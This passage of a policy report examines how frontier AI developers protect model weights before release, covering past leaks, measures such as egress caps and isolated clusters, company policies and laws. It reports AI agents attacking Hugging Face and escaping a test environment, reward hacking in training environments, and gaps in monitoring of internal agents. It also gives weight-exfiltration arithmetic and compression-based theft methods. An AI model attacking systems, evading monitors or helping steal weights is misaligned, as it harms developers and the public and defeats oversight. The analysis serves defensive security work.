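The people who leaked LLaMA, Miqu and Sora published what they had because they wanted others to use it. The group that got into Mythos Preview gave a news agency a demonstration. A security company or a journalist found the exposed xAI keys and the draft about Mythos and told somebody who could correct the mistake, whereas a spy who found the same key or files would have kept quiet. Delaney and Acharya report that security researchers also found a way into DeepSeek's databases in January 2025.

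Accidental exposures are also getting easier to find. Nolan points out that AI coding tools can search large collections of public files and recognise patterns in file names that a person might miss. This helps thieves as much as it helps journalists and security companies.

A state that steals weights has strong reasons to hide the theft, because a developer that suspects nothing may not tighten its security or warn its government. The theft can be hard to notice because the developer still has its own copy. Even a developer that discovers a theft may not announce it, just as OpenAI did not tell the public about the intrusion of early 2023.

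The lack of a publicly known theft by a state is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose each theft has a 10% chance of becoming public. A single theft would then stay secret 90% of the time, and five thefts would all stay secret 59% of the time.

Tech Brew made the cautious point that nobody can be sure other groups did not also get into Mythos Preview. Some experts go further and treat the known leaks as evidence of secret ones. Lindner told Fortune that if a random online group could get in, "it's already been breached by China". That does not follow from the group's access, which shows only that the route was open. An intelligence service could have used it by bribing a contractor or stealing a login, but no public evidence shows that one did. It would also have gained only an account, and would still have needed another route to the weights.

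The public record can also make developers look worse than they are. A company that spots an intruder in its logs can close the account within minutes and tell nobody, so the public learns mainly about its failures. Anthropic's three cases fall within four weeks when journalists were watching it unusually closely, so they do not prove that its security is worse than that of companies with no known leaks.

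The two leaks of weights are a particularly poor guide to what a closed developer might lose. Meta and Mistral both published models as part of their business, so they may have guarded their restricted ones less strictly. The senators noted that Meta called the spread of LLaMA a leak even though its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. Some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked Miqu, until Mensch blamed the customer's employee.

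Neither LLaMA nor Miqu was the most capable model of its time. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the link to LLaMA appeared, and had already been testing it for months. Miqu came close to GPT-4 on one test almost a year after GPT-4's release. No public case involves a thief secretly copying the weights of a developer's newest and strongest model, which is the loss that would matter most before a release.

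## Which protections can be applied before release, and how well do they hold?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can stop a leak like those of Sora and Mythos Preview. But this doesn't protect the model from a thief who gets into the servers, so developers also need other measures.

The table lists eight protections. Its last column is inferred from how each measure works. Some measures are easier to apply before release because the model has few users, but others are harder because researchers are still changing it every day.

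| Measure | What it mainly prevents | Before release, compared with after |
|---|---|---|
| Early access only through the developer's servers | Weight theft through a partner | Easier: the list of users is short |
| Few copies, stored centrally | Theft of forgotten or badly guarded files | Harder: training and testing keep creating copies |
| Approval by two people | Theft by one insider, or with one stolen login | Harder: more staff need the weights |
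| Approved software only | Theft with malicious code | Harder: research code changes daily |
| Egress limit | Theft over the network | Easier, unless training is spread over several sites |
| Marked copies | Nothing directly, but it helps to trace a theft | Easier: few partners hold copies |
| Encryption while chips use the weights | Theft by whoever controls the host computer | Harder: researchers want to inspect the weights |
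| Isolated cluster | Theft and unauthorised use over the internet | Easier: no customers need a connection |

### Early access through the developer's servers

Giving partners accounts instead of weights prevents weight theft through a partner but not unauthorised use, which somebody still has to notice.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip about the contractors who had got into Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A fast response would not have helped if the contractors had held the model's weights.

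A developer can also make a stolen key less useful by restricting where it can be used. Anthropic's systems reject operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved network locations, even if the login is valid. A similar rule for API keys would have helped xAI, whose keys were exposed on a public website.

Hosting causes few problems for the developer's own researchers but more for outside testers, who cannot examine the model's internals and must secure the computers they use to access it. In July 2026, Claude models under test got into real computer systems because a third party had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and then set new rules, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, a test environment may connect only to the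 model's API, and testers must keep the API keys outside that environment. The rules are mainly meant to contain the model, but they also make the keys harder to steal.

### Fewer copies, and fewer people who can read them

A developer can limit the number of copies of its weights by keeping checkpoints in one controlled store, preventing programs from saving weights anywhere else, and deleting checkpoints it no longer needs. Anthropic has technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. Since April 2026, it has also reduced the number of employees and automated programs with permanent access to systems that contain weights, which leaves fewer logins that a thief could steal to reach them.

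Someone who copies an encrypted checkpoint from a shared folder or a discarded drive cannot read it without the key. Encrypting stored files does not help against an intruder in a running job, because the job has to decrypt the weights to use them. OpenAI introduced checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation while developing GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Safety overview*.

A more radical option is to give nobody direct access to the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic considered a pilot in which all work with its models, including internal research and training, would go through APIs. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists the pilot among several candidate projects, of which the company chose two others. API access would suit staff who only need a model's answers, but researchers who study a model's internal workings would need an API that also let them measure and alter those workings, which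 would take time to build.

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve each request for access to the weights, and staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also requires at least one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted group, and it lets the company split a cryptographic key between them so that neither can unlock the weights alone. These rules stop a single disloyal employee or a thief with one stolen login, but not two people who cooperate.

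Requiring two employees to approve each use of the weights becomes less practical as people and programs need the weights more often. ByteDance's jobs loaded checkpoints onto new arrangements of chips about 190 times a day over the six months that Wan and colleagues studied. Two employees could not sensibly review every load, so a developer has to give automated jobs standing permission, and a thief can target those jobs instead. Employees who approve dozens of requests a day may also become less careful, as Anthropic's staff did when approving Claude Code's commands.

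### Approved software only

An allowlist lets a computer run only programs that the company has approved in advance, so malware cannot start even if an employee downloads it. Anthropic uses allowlists on employees' devices.

The SL5 standard sets stricter rules for code in what it calls weight enclaves, the closed-off groups of machines with direct access to the weights. The company tests each piece of code, then adds a cryptographic signature that stops matching if anyone alters the code. The machines run only code with a valid signature. The standard also bans interactive coding (typing commands and seeing the results immediately) in the enclaves.

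Of the eight measures, this is probably the most disruptive for researchers. Those who can now change a line of training code and restart the job within minutes would have to wait for testing and approval. Thiergart and colleagues allow quick experiments with unreviewed code elsewhere on the protected network, in confined environments without access to the weights. But training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals need the weights, so they must take place inside the enclaves. After release, the software that serves customers changes less often and has a narrower task, so it is much easier to review.

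Anthropic's experience in spring 2026 suggests how much work reviews could take. The company was producing reinforcement-learning environments, the software in which a model practises tasks, faster than its systems could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments in production for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them, such as broken tasks and rewards that the model could earn by cheating. Anthropic was looking for training flaws, and deliberately hidden malicious code would be harder to find.

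### A cap on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Network equipment at the boundary of those systems measures outgoing data and blocks or slows whatever exceeds the cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The limit does not stop a thief from physically carrying out a drive.

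A trillion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief would need about 44 hours to send it out at 100 megabits per second, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

A thief can shorten the time needed to steal a model's weights by compressing them first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality if they used some computing power to repair it afterwards.

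| Cap | Uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 2.8 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 12 days | 2 days |

The evidence for these ratios is uneven. At roughly 16-fold compression, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. But a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at only about tenfold compression, although the researchers had spent much less on repairing it. The evidence for ratios near 100 is how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, and the researchers did not fully test what that model could still do. They did find signs that larger models are easier to compress. A developer setting a cap today should therefore plan for 12 days rather than 185, and treat 2 days as possible.

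A cap slows a theft rather than stopping it, which gives the developer time to notice. If the developer has a probability p of detecting the thief each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With p at 1%, the uncompressed theft at 1 megabit per second, which takes 185 days, would succeed 16% of the time. Compression would raise that to 89% if it were 16-fold and 98% if it were 100-fold. Brown and colleagues assumed p was only 0.1%, reasoning that a careful attacker would keep the risk low. At that rate, even the uncompressed theft would succeed 83% of the time.

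Detection can be slow in practice. OpenAI did not learn that its models had attacked Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). In a week, a thief could send out about 76 gigabytes under a cap of 1 megabit per second. That would be enough for the whole model if the thief could compress it by a factor of about 26.

### Why the cap can be tighter before release

The cap on outgoing data has to leave room for the model's answers, so how low it can be set depends largely on the number of users. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user receives about ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. A service with 100 million such users sends out 3 terabytes a day. If a thief could somehow use that whole allowance, they could copy the 2-terabyte model in 16 hours.

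A thousand employees reading the same amount need only 30 megabytes a day in total. At that rate, stealing the weights would take 183 years uncompressed, or nearly two years if the thief compressed them 100-fold. This measure benefits more than any other from having few users.

The advantage is smaller in practice because staff increasingly work through AI agents that generate far more text than a person reads. If each employee's agents sent a thousand times as much out of the protected systems, stealing the model would take 67 days without compression and four days with 16-fold compression. A developer can avoid much of this by running the agents inside the same boundary as the model, so that only their results leave. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who gets images, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video as well as text receives nearly 40,000 times as much data as one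 who gets only text. They suggest putting the language model on separate servers from the systems that generate speech and images, with a tight limit on the data passing between them.

A developer can also compress the model's answers and lower the cap further, because text compresses well and weights generally do not. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which writes the full text and may consult the stronger model only through questions with very short answers. This would make weight theft extremely slow, but researchers who want to see what the new model writes would hardly accept it as their only form of access.

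A thief may also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Brown and colleagues mention that inference verification, combined with a cap, makes this harder. The developer checks that each answer came from the model, so altered text stands out. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had built a prototype by October 2026. The prototype is mainly meant to detect tampering with a model.

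A tight egress cap causes the most trouble during training. Cursor sends updated weights to clusters on two continents after every training step, which would not work under such a cap. Even within one site, developers have to draw the boundary so that training chips can exchange data freely while almost nothing leaves the group. Anthropic already had egress controls in May 2025, which it says are meant to make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It does not publish the cap.

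### Marked copies and other changes to the weights

Some partners, such as a cloud company or a government with its own secure network, may need a copy of the weights. The developer can give each copy a different label, encoded as tiny changes to a secret selection of the weights. If a stolen model turns up, the developer can read the label to find out which copy it came from, much as Mistral may have done with Miqu.

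Brown and colleagues tested a mark of this kind that can hold the exact time and place of origin. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip, and they could still read it without errors after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They considered marking the most attractive of the defences they studied because it takes few resources and works reasonably well. But they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark, and heavy compression might also damage it.

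A mark does not prevent theft, and it is useful only if the developer can examine the stolen weights. An intelligence service that runs its copy on a closed network will never show the file to anyone. The mark is more likely to deter a partner's employee tempted to post the model online.

The other two changes that Brown and colleagues tried were less successful. Training a small model so that its weights were harder to compress increased the compressed size by only 3% to 10%, which would extend a 12-day theft to 13 days at best. They also tried a "moving target", an idea from earlier work, in which the developer keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days should not fit together. The researchers found an easy way around this for a single layer, but recovering a complete model was much harder.

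### Keeping the weights encrypted in use

Ordinary encryption protects the weights only until a computer loads them. Confidential computing extends that protection to the chip that does the calculations. The chip must use a key built into its hardware to prove its identity and show that it is running the approved software before it receives the encrypted weights. It decrypts them internally and encrypts them again before sending them to another chip.

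If this works as intended, an administrator with full control of the host computer cannot read the weights, and neither can someone who taps the cables between chips. This matters especially to developers that train models in other companies' data centres.

Today's chips do not meet the SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host's main processor, while the standard requires the AI chip to protect itself. Chip makers also do not promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware. Current designs cannot prevent an intruder from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data.

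A research design from 2024 removes the dependence on the main processor, but new hardware features take years to reach the market, so developers have to press chip makers for them while the chips are still being planned. A developer could instead restrict its chips to a small set of operations that it has checked for leaks, alone and in combination. This would not require new chips, but it would complicate the software, and researchers could not try a new operation without checking it first.

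### Isolated clusters

The SL5 standard combines most of these measures with an air gap, meaning the network has no connection to the outside world. It is aimed mainly at the period before release and is written for a company that is close to automating AI research and earns more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. Training and internal use take place on the isolated network, with the weights in enclaves inside it.

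Each enclave has to fit in a single building. A physical limit on its connections restricts outgoing data even if every other defence fails, and transfers too large for that limit leave on encrypted drives. These restrictions may make training across several sites infeasible. One speculative workaround is to train at each site separately and carry the updates between them on drives once a day.

Staff could use the network only from specially built rooms with double-door entrances, shielding against radio signals and usually no windows. Wireless devices would be banned. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and anyone outside the most thoroughly vetted group would need an escort.

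The company would also have to screen all data and code from outside, because a spy could plant text that manipulates a model. New material would wait in a separate area for automated checks, and people would review whatever looked suspicious. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to detect such material reliably when a skilled attacker has prepared it.

Anthropic has been studying how much isolation would reduce productivity. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, and it postponed the first phase of the study from May to September to work on more immediate improvements. By October it had built prototype environments and run typical workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it had done little work on physical security to match. The October update does not give the measured loss. Anthropic plans to move some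 of the servers that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future".

A less complete form of isolation is already in use. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that OpenAI requires isolated test environments and restricted network access for work on Astra and other models with strong cyber abilities. Researchers can usually get an exception to such restrictions on request, which limits disruption to their work but leaves more openings than an air gap.

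### Where the companies stand

Google said in 2025 that its security was aligned with SL2, the level that should stop most opportunistic professional attackers but not insiders. Its security may have improved since.

Anthropic's February 2026 account is the most detailed and lists ten controls. Besides those already described, they include physical security keys that resist fake login pages, a rule that only approved devices can connect to systems that hold model weights, separation between parts of the network, and central monitoring for unusual activity. Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, state programmes that specifically target it, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

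The August list has the same ten controls, according to the security blogger's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but did not disclose the caveats or which six controls they cover. The secrecy may be sensible, since the caveats would show a thief where to look, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

The table compares Anthropic's own account with the SL5 draft.

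| Protection | Anthropic in 2026 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Clusters block outgoing traffic by default | No connection to any outside network |
| Software | Approved programs only on employees' devices | Tested and signed code only on machines with direct access to weights |
| Access to weights | A second employee approves | Two people, one of them from the most vetted group |
| Outgoing data | A cap on transfer rates | A physical cap; larger transfers on encrypted drives |
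| Insiders | Sophisticated insiders excluded | Five tiers of vetting and monitoring |

Monitoring is a weak point. The blogger reports that Anthropic's main automated check on its internal AI agents covered 25% of consequential actions in common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models happened in this less-monitored traffic. An agent that helped a thief copy weights might go unnoticed there too. Anthropic wants complete, centralised records of its critical AI development work by January 2027.

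OpenAI increased its protection for one model. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model with "Critical" cyber abilities needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI wrote in August that it had increased testing of its security controls while it could not yet rule out that rating. The measures it describes, such as isolation, encrypted checkpoints and broader monitoring, resemble parts of the SL5 draft. However, a list of measures is hard to place on RAND's scale, which depends on which attackers the measures would stop.

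Both companies slowed other work to make these improvements. Fortune reports that OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and stopped developing most new features. It did this because Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and its exposure was growing faster than its defences. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

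### How long stronger protection would take

The task force behind the SL5 standard wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Its members include security staff from leading AI companies, and the acknowledgements list senior security officials at Anthropic and OpenAI. The March 2026 draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. Even with that preparation, the task force doubts that private companies can vet employees well enough without government help.

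The date is a goal rather than a forecast, and it may come too late. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as early as the start of 2027, which is the situation the standard was written for. The company's own deadline for broadly strengthening its internal systems is July 2027. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the public version of the company's roadmap gives no date for stopping state attackers, although Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt SL4 and protect against insiders up to the chief executive.

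Research on how to secure the training phase is also at an early stage. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, lists a project someone should take on: writing specifications for protecting weights and data during training without making researchers less productive.

Protecting model weights is getting harder. Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and it expects attackers to improve faster than defenders. It also expects stricter customer checks to make stealing the weights more attractive, as blocking distillation does.

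The SL5 task force wants companies to be able to switch to the highest security level within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to work at that level all the time. OpenAI, by comparison, released o3 less than four months after presenting it. A developer that waited for a new model's test results before starting the switch could release the model before the protection was ready. To have the protection ready before release, a developer would have to decide during training or earlier, based on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

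## Do company policies and laws require security before release?

A rule's trigger determines whether it requires a developer to protect a model before release. Rules triggered by release don't cover the period before it. Rules triggered by a test result cover that period only if the company runs the test early enough. Rules triggered by training or internal use could cover the whole period, but the existing ones largely let the company decide how much protection to provide.

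### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy covering three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines two levels of capability in each field, "High" and "Critical". For example, a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is High in cybersecurity.

Models that OpenAI rates High need safeguards against misuse only by the time they are released, but OpenAI also promises "appropriate security controls as they are developed" for these models, so protection of the weights should begin before release. The listed controls include encryption, strictly limited access, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, and security staff on call around the clock. OpenAI does not specify how strong an attacker these controls should stop.

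The rule for Critical models is stricter. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" for that level. Models that have reached Critical, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, need additional protection "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". The promise to halt, read literally, requires OpenAI only to write the standards down, but another part of the policy requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

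OpenAI's policy does not cover every internal model. OpenAI tests all frontier models it plans to release and internal agents that represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". It tests other models during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. If a model has not reached the High capability level, its fine-tuned or compressed versions normally need no further measures, unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant jump in ability.

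OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a deputy decides, and the board can reverse the decision. In July 2026, outside experts questioned this judgement after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, attacked Hugging Face. Several experts thought the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold because it had found and combined previously unknown flaws without human direction (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

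One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, acknowledged that the wording is open to dispute. One of the two definitions of Critical requires attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It later called Astra, which had no part in the attack, the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently never rated the unreleased model Critical.

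### What OpenAI did about Astra

Astra is the only documented test of the Critical rule. The table draws on OpenAI's safety overview of the released model and three OpenAI announcements: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
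| After the July attack | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical for Astra; paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Still held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and many jobs involving Astra |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
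| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI strengthened the protection of Astra's weights 25 days before it rated the model Critical. It could act early because its policy also covers models that are forecast to reach Critical. If it had waited for the formal rating, the stricter rules would have applied for only two days before release.

However, OpenAI did not halt all development. It continued smaller training runs under stricter controls, and it paused some work because of the Hugging Face attack rather than Astra's test results. Whether this kept OpenAI's promise depends on whether the company had "specified" a Critical standard by then. The 2025 policy gives detailed examples only for High, and OpenAI had expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, it was still planning that update.

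OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, and it reported that the measures also required substantial engineering work and delayed research. A company that must take such measures whenever it rates a model Critical has a reason to delay the rating.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's policy used to work in a similar way. Under the first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic changed the policy substantially in February 2026.

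Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own goals, and regular risk reports. It includes SL4 only as an industry recommendation. Anthropic's own security plans are in the roadmap, which the company can revise. In April, for example, it replaced a completed research goal with more detailed ones.

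The risk reports do not depend on a product launch, so they can cover internal models, as the August report did with Model 2. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of these reports. But the reports describe risks and safeguards without setting a fixed level of protection. In August, Anthropic concluded that it did not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

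The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the only one of the three policies that ties measured capabilities directly to RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for a model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with these research abilities. As with OpenAI's policy, the company has to test a model before it knows which level applies.

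### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies from the training stage. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A helpful-only version of a covered model is therefore covered too, even if the developer never tests it separately.

The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against both outsiders and insiders. "Unreleased" refers to the weights, not the product, so the duty applies before and after launch. For example, anyone can buy access to GPT-6 Astra, but its weights are unreleased. The law does not set a minimum level of security.

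The law also covers internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer's framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally". Normally every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address this law and the European rules. For unreleased weights, the framework lists encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by more than one person and detailed access logs. Its risk assessments cover externally deployed models, but they cover internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. It defines its highest cybersecurity tier in almost the same words as Critical but does not repeat the promise to halt development. That promise appears only in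 the voluntary policy, so California probably could not enforce it as part of the framework.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its unreleased model could therefore have no duty to report the theft under this part of the law.

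New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely. Charnock and colleagues note that the Act also requires a policy on risks from internal use and confidential quarterly summaries. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's.

### The European research exemption

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, applies this duty "along the entire model lifecycle". Each signatory defines which attackers its security should stop, but must include insiders and non-state outsiders.

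The code's security measures are well suited to the period between training and release. A company should keep a register of every device and place where it stores weights, which would help it find forgotten checkpoints. It should also encrypt stored weights and raise an alarm if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device. These duties last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

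Europe's reporting rule is also broader than California's. Under the code, companies must report a serious security breach that includes the theft of weights within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

These rules may not apply to a model that is not yet on the market. The Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On this reading, the Act did not govern the security of Mythos Preview while Anthropic was training and testing it, and may never govern a model like Model 2.

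The opposing reading relies on three other parts of the Act and on the European Commission's guidance:

- The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so it may not protect a company whose test agents reach other people's systems.
- "Putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for the company's own use in the Union. A model that writes production code every day is arguably in service and no longer under test.
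- The Act's preamble states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.
- The Commission's guidelines count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pretraining run.

These points are persuasive for a model that the company later sells in Europe. The Commission could ask how the company protected the weights during training, because training is part of the lifecycle of a product on the European market. The points are weaker for a model that only staff in California ever use, because that model is not in service in the Union, and the same preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes under certain conditions.

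If a thief copied a model during training and the developer then cancelled the release, the developer could argue that the Act never applied because the model never reached the market.

Other laws may leave more room for interpretation. In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that in most of these texts, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. But a developer deciding how much to spend on security may prefer the narrower reading until a court or regulator rejects it.

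### Proposals for disclosing internal models

Charnock and colleagues argue that existing rules ask for reports on internal use without specifying what should be in them. They propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer separate reports to an extra section in a released model's system card, because a system card may leave out internal work that did not contribute to that model. Four disclosures have priority:

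- which worrying behaviours the company monitors in its models, and how it would respond to them
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- which safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training systems for frontier models a human expert reviews, and how

The comparison with public models would help outsiders most in judging the risk of theft, because they could estimate how far ahead internal models are without relying only on anonymous testimony and occasional mathematical proofs. But it would also help a thief choose a target and decide when to steal it. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing only summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. For example, a company could tell regulators immediately which family an internal model belongs to and tell the public after a short delay.

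The proposal is less useful on security itself. Its questions cover who can use internal models, but not where the weights are or which attackers the company could stop. The researchers also considered asking how many internal models were in use and for how long. The answers would show how long the pre-deployment window lasts, but the researchers gave these questions lower priority.

Stix and colleagues recommend that a company write a system card before its staff start using a highly advanced model, and share the card with selected employees and government agencies. They also recommend limiting each person's access to what their work requires, possibly with security clearances for the highest tier of access.

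### The rules by trigger

The last column of the table is inferred from each rule's trigger, for the case of a strong model that a company uses only internally, in the United States, and never tests for dangerous abilities.

| Rule | Trigger | Security duty | Untested internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy (voluntary) | A High or Critical rating, or a forecast of Critical | Controls during development; a halt until Critical standards exist | Probably no duty unless OpenAI forecasts Critical |
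| Anthropic's policy (voluntary) | Regular risk reports and the roadmap's dates | No fixed level; the company sets its own goals | A report may mention it |
| Google DeepMind's policy (voluntary) | A measured capability | SL2 to SL4, as a recommendation | No recommended level |
| EU AI Act and code | Sale or service in the EU, probably reaching back to training | Adequate protection against attackers the company names; report theft within five days | Probably not covered |
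| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Publish security practices and follow them; report theft only after death or injury | Covered, with no minimum level |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Covered, with no minimum level |
| US order of June 2026 (voluntary) | The developer's request for a review | Security terms for government access | Not covered unless the developer asks |

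Few of these rules therefore apply to a model that a company never releases or evaluates. The state laws are the main exception, because they apply based on the amount of computing used in training, which a developer knows without testing the model's abilities. But a developer can comply with California's law by following its own security practices, even if they are modest, and the state may never learn of a theft that causes no injury.

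## Should security effort concentrate on the window?

Existing rules mostly let developers decide how to divide their security effort between unreleased models and those they already sell. The evidence favours strong protection well before release, but not cutting that protection on launch day. A launch changes who can use the model, but stolen weights lose their value only as other models catch up.

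A developer can concentrate its security effort on unreleased models by adding protection for them or by taking staff and money away from protecting released ones. The published proposals call for adding protection, which is much easier to justify.

### Differential security

The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that frontier developers commit jointly to "differential security". Each company would list its internal models, identify those that pose more risk than its best public model, and protect them more strongly by default. Protection would increase with risk, but even the lowest level would have to withstand OC4 operations. The essay estimates that leading developers are at about SL3, so they would have to move up at least one level for these models.

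This proposal selects models by their risk rather than their release date. It would include a helpful-only copy of a released model, even though the public can already use the ordinary version, but exclude an unreleased model that is no more dangerous than the company's public product.

RAND (2024) had already suggested that security measures could depend on each model's assessed risk and could apply by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed. The default matters most early in a model's life, when staff may start using it before the company has finished testing it.

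Other industries also match security to risk. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that matching requirements to an organisation's risk and capacity avoids needless burdens and makes compliance more likely. In the strictest of its options for AI, developers would register their models with a government regulator and face security requirements based on a risk tier.

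According to the essay, differential security would reduce the number of ways to reach the riskiest models and let a company test stricter working conditions on a small scale before extending them to everyone. The essay presents this as a minimum and a starting point, and does not suggest weaker protection for released models.

### Why training is hard to undo

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made a different argument for early protection. A developer can take a model off the API if customers misuse it, or stop internal use if employees do. But stopping a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights already exist. METR therefore calls training "much less reversible" than internal use or public release.

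METR recommends that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely, and secure their existing weights before they build more powerful models. It compares AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which need strong security long before they have anything to sell.

A developer could in principle reverse the training by deleting the weights, but it would have to find every checkpoint and branch, and few companies would destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A more realistic option is to move an unused model to encrypted drives with no network connection. This removes most of the risk but stops anyone from using the model.

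METR's argument applies equally after release, since taking a product off the market does not delete its weights either. It is therefore a reason to start protecting a model early and to keep protecting it after launch.

### How much of the expected loss falls before release?

A simple model can estimate how much of the expected loss from theft falls within the window. It extends the earlier worked example and uses four quantities:

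- G is the length of the window in months, and also the new model's lead over public models when the window opens.
- L is the number of months by which the thief's best alternative trails the public models.
- a is the share of the stolen model's value that an API account would give the thief after release, from 0 to 1.
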